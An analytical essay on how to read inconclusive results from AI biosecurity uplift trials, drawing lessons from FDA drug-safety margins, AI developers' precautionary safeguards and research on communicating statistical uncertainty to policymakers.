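The trial rules out a doubling of the success rate on three tasks (the warm-up, growing cells and assembling DNA), but not on the other two. The warm-up and growing cells were so easy that a doubling was impossible or nearly so. If 55% of people succeed without help, even a perfect assistant can't multiply that rate by more than about 1.8.

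The best evidence of a benefit is for growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (one-sided P = 0.025). A two-sided test would double the P value to 0.05. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each one a separate skill. They write in their discussion that access to models "did improve cell culture performance", which is more definite than their result for all 153 participants (P = 0.059). The earlier successes make a real benefit fairly likely, but its size is uncertain.

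Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. The five tasks in OpenAI's study were not independent either. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

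Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### "Did not substantially increase"

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a "modest performance benefit". Both phrases have some support, but neither conveys how uncertain the results are.

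The first is reasonable if "substantially" refers to percentage points, since the upper limit is about 7 points. It isn't justified if a doubling counts as substantial, because all three intervals for the ratio include 2. The abstract doesn't specify the scale, and most readers will probably take the phrase as a general finding that the models gave little help.

Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that uplift is "likely modest" and that the upper limit excludes effects over 2.6-fold. "Modest" describes the best Bayesian estimate, an increase of about 40% on a typical task, but the interval around that estimate runs from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling. A 2.6-fold increase in people's ability to build a virus would not be modest, so the upper limit doesn't support that description. The abstract does report the interval, so careful readers can notice the problem.

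### How others described the result

Active Site wrote that the null result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if a large effect means a gain of 15 or 20 points, but Active Site doesn't put a number on "large", and it reports uplift as a ratio in the same summary. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the trial's researchers, who wrote that models had no significant effect on "end-to-end success". The claim is accurate because of the word "significant", but "end-to-end" could mislead because participants did the core tasks as separate exercises. Hong and colleagues warn that nobody combined them into a complete workflow.

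In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave the counts correctly and quoted two of the trial's senior researchers. Joe Torres said the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background, while Luca Righetti said the fact that any novices succeeded should not be dismissed. Both may be right, because Torres was talking about how much difference the models made and Righetti about how many novices could do the work. Five of the nine people who finished had no AI, so part of Righetti's worry would remain even if models gave no help.

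According to the same article, people who relied more heavily on chatbots "performed no better" than those who used them sparingly. This misreads another null result, and the mistake began in the paper, where Hong and colleagues wrote that heavier users "did not perform better" on the cell-growing task. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with heavier use being very helpful or somewhat harmful. Even a clear association would have been hard to interpret, since people may use a chatbot more because they are struggling.

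The Hindustan Times article also calls the trial the first randomised test of uplift in a laboratory, although the Los Alamos researchers had already assigned their ten volunteers at random. That error is harmless, but a reviewer on an online forum made a more serious one the same month, claiming that no group had completed all the core tasks. Nine of the 153 novices (5.9%) had completed them. If none had, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on novices' success rate at about 2%. The reviewer acknowledged that both laboratory trials lacked power, but still concluded that any existing uplift for novices was too small to be dangerous. The trials can't support that conclusion without a decision about how much uplift would be dangerous.

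### Why people failed

Some commentators thought the result confirmed that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing the work. If so, written advice might never help novices much, however good it is. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, investigated this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by studying participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 participants with access to models had requested the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task, so nearly four in five of those 56 seemed to have failed at the practical work.

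But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. The other 29 could have succeeded, though four of them used the right pieces with the wrong method. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 12 of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 of 56, or 21%. With so few people, the interval around the 41% runs from about 26% to 59%.

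If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen the right ones and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because people who could recognise the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory, but it suggests that wrong choices could have hidden a sizeable benefit.

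These counts cover only people with models, so they can't show that the models caused the wrong choices. Some participants may have asked poor questions or ignored good advice, and people without models could have made the same mistakes. In the original analysis, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the models are a plausible cause. But the title of their article assumes that the models didn't help, when the trial established only that any help was too small or too uncertain to detect.

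The results for growing cells also count against a simple explanation based on tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected this task to be difficult because it relies on careful technique and judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial shows that some novices can learn several of the basic skills in eight weeks, even without AI. It doesn't settle how hard the routes to misuse are, because it used a harmless virus and left out much of what an attacker would have to do.

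### When a null result expires

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that models made in the trial. They also found that the newer models handle badly written questions better, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. The newer models might therefore help novices more, but only if novices can use the better advice in a laboratory. This can't be assumed, because the models in the trial already beat experts on many biology tests and still appeared to help novices much less than forecasters expected.

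The trial's intervals cover only how much the models tested in the summer of 2025 helped the people who took part. They don't limit how much a better model could help. For example, the interval excludes a gain of 15 points for the 2025 models, but a 2026 model could produce one without contradicting the trial's results. Novices are also likely to become better at using chatbots.

If a trial finds that one model substantially helps novices, a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much, unless the company adds effective safeguards. A null result doesn't support a similar prediction about the next model. An official who is told that "models do not significantly help novices" therefore needs the date as well as the uncertainty interval. Hong and colleagues sensibly put "Mid-2025" in their title, but other people often leave out the date when they summarise the work.

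New models can arrive faster than researchers can publish. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants had little time to use it. According to the Hindustan Times, developers released four more leading models with better biological abilities in the six months Active Site took to publish. Torres told the newspaper that these models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences, a problem participants had faced. Active Site planned to run a follow-up trial later in 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described studies with more advanced models as future work.

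Repeating the whole trial for every model isn't practical. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) puts the cost of a well-powered uplift study in the millions and reports a proposal for keeping the results useful for longer. Researchers would record in detail how participants used a model, identify which successes and failures mattered, and match these to test questions they could put to each new model. The Los Alamos researchers had recommended much the same. Probably the best argument for their interest in mechanisms is that an estimate of uplift is soon out of date, whereas researchers can use a record of the mistakes that stopped people to decide what to check in the next model.

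Such tests would need regular updating. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many existing test questions no longer reveal much about newer models' abilities, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult questions thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Researchers would also have to check occasionally that better test scores still correspond to better laboratory results. The mistakes that hold novices back may come to differ from those in 2025, so a model that passes every test based on the old mistakes could still fail, or help, in ways nobody had measured.

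## Acting when harm has not been ruled out

Because testing often lags behind new models, officials and company boards will regularly have to act on inconclusive results. The right response depends on whether the study tested for a benefit or a harm. If a trial of a new medicine is inconclusive, doctors keep prescribing the old one, and a company that believes in its drug can pay for a larger trial. If a safety study is inconclusive, and the law treats a product as safe until proven harmful, the product stays on sale and its maker has little reason to pay for more research.

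An ordinary significance test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is an effect. The company selling a product therefore usually has to prove its benefits, but the people worried about the product have to prove its harms. Suppose a drug raises the risk of a heart attack by half. A trial in which about 40 patients have heart attacks will show "no significant difference" about three times in four, whereas a trial with 500 heart attacks will do so less than 1% of the time. A company that only wanted to report "no harm found" would therefore have a reason to run the small trial.

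### Heart risk from diabetes drugs

In December 2008, the FDA, the US drug regulator, moved this burden onto the makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes. Until then, manufacturers had only needed to show that their drugs lowered blood sugar (American Medical News, 2009). But people with type 2 diabetes are two to four times as likely as other people to have heart disease, and no approved diabetes drug had convincingly reduced that risk. A drug could have lowered blood sugar while causing heart attacks, and the usual three- to six-month trials would probably have missed the harm.

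The new rules are in the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies were to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease among patients on the new drug and in a control group, then calculate the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. If the upper end was 1.8 or more, the company needed more data before it applied for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial to bring the upper end below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another heart trial. This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 afterwards.

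Four invented trials show how this differs from an ordinary test. Each has equal groups and few events relative to the number of patients.

| Events without and with the drug | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.86 | No significant difference | More data needed |
| 50 and 50 | 1.0 | 0.68 to 1.48 | No significant difference | Approval possible, then another trial |
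| 350 and 350 | 1.0 | 0.86 to 1.16 | No significant difference | Approval possible, usually no further heart trial |
| 200 and 300 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.79 | Significant harm | Below 1.8, but still a concern |

The FDA anticipated results like the one in the last row. It warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8, and told companies to consider the whole interval.

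Under these rules, a small trial no longer helps a company with a harmful drug. If the drug raises the risk by half, a trial with 40 events has only about an 8% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit. Even a completely safe drug would fail slightly more than half the time in a trial that small, so its maker has good reason to run a larger one. The FDA also told companies to include older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks, and suggested that trials last at least two years.

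This made the trials expensive. To have a 90% chance of meeting the limit, a company with a safe drug needs about 120 events for the 1.8 limit and about 610 for the 1.3 limit. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 610 events means following about 10,000 patients for three years. Even a drug that met the stricter limit could cause harm. At the same event rate, a ratio of 1.3 would mean 6 extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. The FDA did not explain in the guidance how it chose 1.8 and 1.3.

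By October 2018, companies had completed such trials for eight drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk Assessments* (2018). RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reported that none of the trials run after the guidance had found an increase in ischaemic events, which are caused by a blocked blood supply and include heart attacks. Some drugs reduced cardiovascular risk, and the FDA approved two of them, Jardiance and Victoza, for preventing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes.

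That October, the FDA asked its advisers to discuss how useful both limits were, and whether results for one drug should count for others in the same class. In March 2020, it published a draft to replace the 2008 guidance (FDA, 2020). Pink Sheet called the old guidance "controversial" and reported that companies could now skip the dedicated heart trials, but their main pre-approval trials would have to be longer and cover more kinds of harm.

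There was reason to run these expensive trials even though they did not find the danger they were looking for. Nobody knew in 2008 what the results would be, and the trials found benefits that shorter studies of blood sugar would have missed. Eight drugs is a small sample. If they were independent, up to 31% of similar drugs could still raise the risk, by the same calculation as for eight people who all fail a task. The results are more reassuring about a new drug that closely resembles one of the eight than about an entirely new type.

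### What developers could not rule out

AI companies have voluntarily adopted a similar approach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections called AI Safety Level 3, which block a narrow range of answers related to weapons and make the model harder to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed these protections but could not rule it out. The company's policy at the time required them unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a danger threshold.

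Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4. One of Anthropic's reasons was the small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. On the graders' scale, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Before interpreting this result, Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. These seem to be the only numerical margins for uplift that any developer or government has published.

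The estimate for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger. That was sensible, because the 95% interval for the ratio is wide enough to include 2.8 under each of three possible readings of the data. Anthropic reports each average as "± 13%" without explaining what the range means. The interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 if that range is the spread of individual scores, 1.4 to 4.4 if it is a 95% interval for each average, and 0.8 to 7.6 if it is a standard error.

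Anthropic was less cautious about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. People who used it scored 1.70 times as much as the control group, and Anthropic concluded that it did not need the stronger protections. But the upper end of the interval around this estimate is about 2.5, 3.0 or 5.3, depending on what the published range means, so the trial may not have ruled out an uplift of 2.8. Anthropic had other evidence too, including expert reviewers' finding that Sonnet 4 was similar to the previous model. Still, Anthropic seems to have compared its limits mainly with the best estimate, whereas the FDA compared its limits with the upper end of the interval.

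The higher margin, a fivefold uplift, was impossible to reach because the control group scored 25%, and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, presumably meant a difference of 80 percentage points, which would also have been impossible because the largest possible difference was 75.

When a margin is close to the edge of an interval, the choice of formula can also determine whether the result falls within the margin. Anthropic based its margins on an analysis of real-world risk, so one could try applying them to Active Site's laboratory trial. The published upper limit of 2.62 is below the 2.8 margin, but the simple formula used for the invented trials gives 2.83. Ministers should not base a decision on that difference. Anthropic also keeps some of its thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive,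 although it shares its complete assessment with outside testers.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI chose to treat the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. The Hindustan Times reports that Google also strengthened its precautions that year.

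OpenAI gives no number for its threshold. "No definitive evidence" is also less helpful to an official than "could not rule out", because the first phrase could describe anything from a vague suspicion to near-certainty.

In their 2026 documents, both companies use the word "treat". Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. In August, OpenAI said it was "treating" new versions of two GPT-5.6 models as High in the biological and chemical domain. This wording makes clear which safeguards apply, but an official can't tell from it whether the company has found strong evidence of uplift or has merely failed to rule it out. The difference matters to a minister considering models from other companies that may have no such safeguards.

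These safeguards are less disruptive than withholding a model. Anthropic expected only a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, and it could exempt trusted users. It also said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 didn't need them. Because a company can remove a filter that proves unnecessary, adding one on weak evidence is easier to justify.

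### Two positions on weak evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments shouldn't wait for strong evidence before passing any regulation. The paper considers the existing evidence biased because companies choose what to disclose, harms that are hard to measure get less attention, and the industry pays for much of the research. A lack of past disasters is not very reassuring either. The paper points out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. By the usual calculation for zero events, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

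Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. People can misuse such calls, as those companies did, but a particular request for evidence may still be reasonable. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone "substantive" rules, which restrict what developers may do with their systems. They want "process" rules now, because these would produce the missing evidence. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, allow independent assessments and report serious incidents.

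Casper and colleagues argue that this would be a much lighter burden than restrictions on the systems themselves, and that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding parts. Their argument is convincing for registration, but less so for a large uplift trial, which can cost millions and may expose more people to dangerous information.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) ask whether the evidence supports the claim that AI increases biological risk. They argue that a good answer needs a sound explanation of how a model would increase the risk and a rigorous way to test that explanation, and they found that researchers had neither. They concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons, and that any danger lay in the future. They want policymakers to support better research instead of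 relying on or requiring tests that lack rigour.

They cite the null results from RAND and OpenAI as evidence that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk, although neither study ruled out sizeable gains. The caption of their table says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of one result as unclear. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

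Their other argument is better, and it doesn't depend on null results. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so better information might barely change the chance of a successful attack. Peppin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study every stage together, and to pay more attention to models built specifically for biology. They add that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

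The two positions are closer than they look, and Casper co-wrote both papers. Neither group proposes banning general-purpose language models on the evidence it reviews, and both want better studies. In the meantime, Casper and colleagues want governments to make developers carry out risk assessments, whereas Peppin and colleagues worry about requiring assessments whose results nobody can interpret.

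Further statistical analysis of the same studies won't settle this, because much of the disagreement is about how likely people are to attempt an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that many malicious people lack only the ability. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, replies that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history killed five people. An uplift trial can't show who is right, because it measures only what people can do when researchers ask them to try. Participants in the debate also disagree about the consequences of being wrong and about who should pay to find out.

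### A cheap safeguard and an expensive one

Suppose the tool in the small invented trial, whose interval ran from 0.65 to 3.0, could help people do something dangerous. For simplicity, assume that it will cause $100 million of harm if it more than doubles success, and none otherwise. A filter would cost $0.5 million and prevent half of the harm. Withdrawing the tool would prevent all of the harm but cost $30 million, mostly in lost benefits to ordinary users.

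The filter costs $0.5 million and would save $50 million if there were more than a doubling, so it is worth buying if the chance of that is above 1%. Withdrawing the tool is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%. After this trial, the chance was 18% for someone with a flat prior and 1.9% for the sceptic. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, which is the price of the measure plus the cost of the remaining harm multiplied by its probability.

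| Choice | Expected cost at 18% | Expected cost at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $18 million | $1.9 million |
| Add the filter | $9.5 million | $1.45 million |
| Withdraw the tool | $30 million | $30 million |

Both people should add the filter and keep the tool, even if they disagree about the prior. If the filter cost $5 million because it blocked a lot of legitimate work, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of more than a doubling were at least 10%. The person with the flat prior would still add it, but the sceptic would not.

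After the large invented trial with 104 successes, the chance of more than a doubling was below 0.001%, so the filter would prevent less than $500 of expected harm. On these assumptions, even this cheap safeguard would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

### When a larger study is worth its price

A larger study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a study could show with certainty whether the tool more than doubles success. If it does, the best choice would be to withdraw the tool, at a cost of $30 million. If it doesn't, no action would be needed. For someone who puts the chance of more than doubling at 18%, the expected cost after the study would be $5.4 million (18% of $30 million), compared with $9.5 million for adding the filter now, so the study would be worth up to $4.1 million. For the sceptic, it would be worth about $0.9 million.

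Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one gave the wrong answer one time in ten, whether or not the tool was harmful, its value would fall to about $0.9 million at the 18% probability and about $0.35 million for the sceptic. Much of the loss comes from false alarms, which would lead people to withdraw a harmless tool.

A study's value also depends on the available options. If withdrawing the tool cost $200 million, it would not be worthwhile even if the tool were certainly dangerous. A study could then at most show that the filter was unnecessary, so even a perfect one would be worth only about $0.4 million. If instead every amount in the original example were 100 times larger, the imperfect study would be worth about $90 million at the 18% probability. A multimillion-dollar uplift trial would then be cheap, as long as someone was prepared to act on the result.

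The burden of proof affects who is willing to pay for a study. If the developer may sell the tool until someone proves harm, it has no financial reason to fund a study, because the result can only lead to new restrictions. Governments or charities would have to pay. If the developer must instead keep the tool off the market until a study rules out danger, and it bears the whole $30 million cost of withdrawal, a perfect study would be worth up to $24.6 million to it at the same 18% probability of harm. The developer would then have a strong motive to pay, but also a motive to influence the result, which is a good reason to have independent researchers run the study and publish their margin beforehand.

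A study also has to finish while its result is still useful. If it takes a year and a new version replaces the tool after 18 months, the result can affect decisions for only the last six months. If the costs and harms are spread evenly over the 18 months, the perfect study's value falls from $4.1 million to about $1.4 million.

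## Wording the result, with a worked briefing

Before a minister can compare a filter, a ban and a larger study, someone must explain which effects are still possible, usually in a few sentences. Researchers have tested several ways of writing such explanations, but few of their experiments involved null results and most of the readers were members of the public, so anyone briefing a minister has to apply their findings with some care.

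### GRADE's standard sentences

Many medical reviewers use the GRADE system, judging the size of an effect separately from the certainty of the evidence for it. They rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating depends partly on the width of the confidence interval, but also on possible bias in the studies and how well they fit the question. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides standard sentences for combinations of effect size and certainty. The table shows some of them for a treatment (X) meant to reduce something.

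| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces it slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces it slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce it slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
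| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

Santesso and colleagues developed the list through workshops and a survey of 110 people. They planned to revise any sentence that more than 40% of respondents found unacceptable. For a result close to no effect, 20% rejected "results in little to no difference" and 35–40% rejected "does not reduce". Many commented that nobody should write "does not" about such a result, but it is still on the list. Respondents also pointed out that readers could take "may" to mean "may or may not".

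The survey measured whether people found the sentences acceptable, not whether readers understood them. Most respondents (72%) were specialists in review or guideline methods, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews.

The sentences have a more serious weakness for null results, because the words for size depend on the best estimate, not the interval. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that raises quality of life by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, when a change of 1 point would matter to patients. When certainty is low, they would write that the treatment "may have little to no effect on quality of life". But the interval includes a benefit more than twice the size that matters to patients and a harm nearly twice that size. The sentence about masks in the 2023 Cochrane review, "probably makes little or no difference", fits the same template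 and misled people for the same reason.

Santesso and colleagues make a good case against relying on the interval alone. It reflects only chance, so when studies are biased or tested the wrong people, the real uncertainty is wider than the interval. They also warn against reading a wide interval as "no effect", and they allow reviewers to report the estimate, interval and certainty rating instead of a single sentence. That is the better choice for an inconclusive result. An early version of their system had six categories of effect that accounted for the interval's width. They dropped these because the certainty rating already covers width, but a reader who sees only "may" can't tell whether the problem was a wide interval or a badly run study.

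The template leaves much to judgement, as Active Site's laboratory trial shows. In that trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI models and 5 of 76 without them completed the core tasks. Reviewers who rated the certainty as low could write that the models "may result in little to no difference". If they preferred the researchers' combined estimate, a ratio of 1.32, they could write that the models "may increase completion slightly". If they rated the certainty as very low, they would write that the evidence is very uncertain. A minister would not learn from any of these sentences that a doubling is still possible or that a gain of 15 percentage points is not.

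### How readers understood the wording

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, ran two randomised trials of this kind of wording, one in the United States and one in Norway. Participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses helps to prevent COVID-19. The summary stated the certainty of the evidence in GRADE wording, stated it in plainer wording such as "not very confident", or did not state it explicitly. Half of the versions also gave a margin of error, from a small reduction in the chance of infection to a small increase. Because that range includes no effect, the trials are the closest available test of how the public reads a null result.

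Participants then said how sure anyone could be about the effect. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

| Wording about certainty | Margin of error | Correct in the US | Correct in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not shown | 21% | 42% |
| None | Shown | 22% | 46% |
| Plain | Not shown | 37% | 53% |
| Plain | Shown | 28% | 37% |
| GRADE | Not shown | 33% | 42% |
| GRADE | Shown | 22% | 48% |

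Plain wording helped, but even with the best version about half of the Norwegians and more than 60% of the Americans chose a wrong answer. The margin of error seemed to cancel much of the benefit, because people who saw it alongside the plain wording were more likely to overcorrect and call the evidence "very unsure".

Holst and colleagues' conclusion that plain language, "but not GRADE language", was better than saying nothing about certainty is too strong. They themselves called the effect of GRADE wording inconclusive on another question, whether enough was known to be sure. The odds of a correct answer to that question were 1.34 times as high with GRADE wording as with no wording, and the interval from 0.79 to 2.28 includes the 2.05 they found for plain wording. For the question in the table, a direct comparison among people who did not see the margin of error, pooled across the two countries,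 gives plain wording an advantage of about 7 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −4 to 18. Plain wording is a sensible choice, but the trials don't show that GRADE wording fails.

Holst and colleagues also asked participants which of four statements best matched the margin of error. Only 27% of those who had seen the margin chose the right one, that glasses may reduce the chance of infection a little but might increase it a little. Random guessing would give 25%. However, only 2% of those who had not seen the margin chose that statement, so seeing it did help some readers. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. Adding an interval to a briefing is therefore unlikely to be enough, and an adviser should also write out what its two ends mean.

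The wording affected what people intended to do, even though the evidence for glasses was the same in every version. In the US trial, 36% of those who read the version with no uncertainty said they would wear or recommend glasses during a surge of infections. Adding a margin of error together with either plain or GRADE wording lowered that share by about 21 percentage points.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

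Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear the public will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. They used ordinary statistics, such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some people saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a vague warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

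Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.24), while the vague warning lowered it by 0.55 (0.35 to 0.74). The range barely changed trust in the people who produced the number, but the warning lowered it by 0.21. An official who worries about trust should therefore give the range rather than write only that "there is some uncertainty".

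The first of these experiments also produced a null result that was easy to misread. The range lowered trust by 0.21 points on the rating scale, with an interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.01. Van der Bles and colleagues wrote at that stage that only the vague warning had reduced trust. When they pooled all four experiments, they found that ranges also reduced it slightly.

In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. They suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. This fits the evidence that policymakers give too little weight to precision. For a briefing, the most useful context is probably the decision itself. A minister learns more from "anything from no help to a doubling" than from "0.8 to 2.0".

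Readers on the BBC site saw that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some also saw that the new figure could be between 3.7% and 4.1%. The researchers detected no effect of showing this range on trust. Because the range included the old figure, a careful reader might have wondered whether unemployment had risen at all. The survey measured whether people trusted the uncertain number, but not whether they understood that the reported change might not be real.

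*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no detectable effect on trust in its source, whereas a vague warning could lower both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, gave similar results for forecasts. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number.

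None of these experiments used a null result from a trial. A range would probably also be better than a vague warning for null results, but a minister who expects a yes or no may react differently from a participant reading about tigers.

### Probability words and charts

Van der Bles and colleagues note that people differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives each probability word it uses an official numerical range. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), a study across 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people understood these words as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the official ranges.

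These statements were about the climate, but the same solution is easy to use for null results. "Unlikely (about a 7% chance)" is only a few words longer than "unlikely". For a trial result, the number has to come from a Bayesian analysis or from the adviser's own judgement, and the adviser should say which in the briefing.

Charts can mislead even when every number on them is correct. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared two kinds of error bar in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*. One showed the confidence interval around each group's average, and the other showed the much wider range in which most individual results fall. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it.

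For example, suppose a course raises test scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, and researchers test 1,000 people who took it and 1,000 who didn't. The confidence intervals around the two averages are narrow enough to leave a clear gap between them, so the course looks very effective. But if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who took the course would have the higher score only about 56% of the time.

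This problem is most likely in large studies with significant results. In a small study with a null result, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so a reader is more likely to see "no difference" than a large difference. For the laboratory trial, where each person either finished or didn't, the safest chart is probably 77 dots with 4 filled in beside 76 dots with 5 filled in. A minister could see at a glance that few people succeeded in either group and that the number who did differs by one. The chart would not show which effects are still possible, so it would need a sentence underneath to explain that.

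### A standard from US intelligence

Ministers who deal with biological weapons also read intelligence reports, which have their own rules about uncertainty. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets these rules for the intelligence agencies in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms.

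| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ICD 203 also requires analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Likelihood is a probability, while confidence depends on things such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

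The Bayesian analysis of the laboratory trial illustrates the distinction. It gave a 78% probability that AI models had helped at all with the core tasks, which is "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. An analyst could add, in a new sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low because only nine people finished and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. The probability that the models had more than doubled success was about 7%, or "very unlikely".

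In a medical review that follows GRADE, "probably" means that the evidence is of moderate certainty, while in an intelligence report that follows ICD 203 it means a probability of 55–80%. A security official who reads that a tool "probably makes little or no difference" could reasonably conclude that there is at least a one in five chance that it does make a difference, although the reviewers never estimated that chance. Writers who use probability words in a briefing should therefore state which meaning they intend, or give the number.

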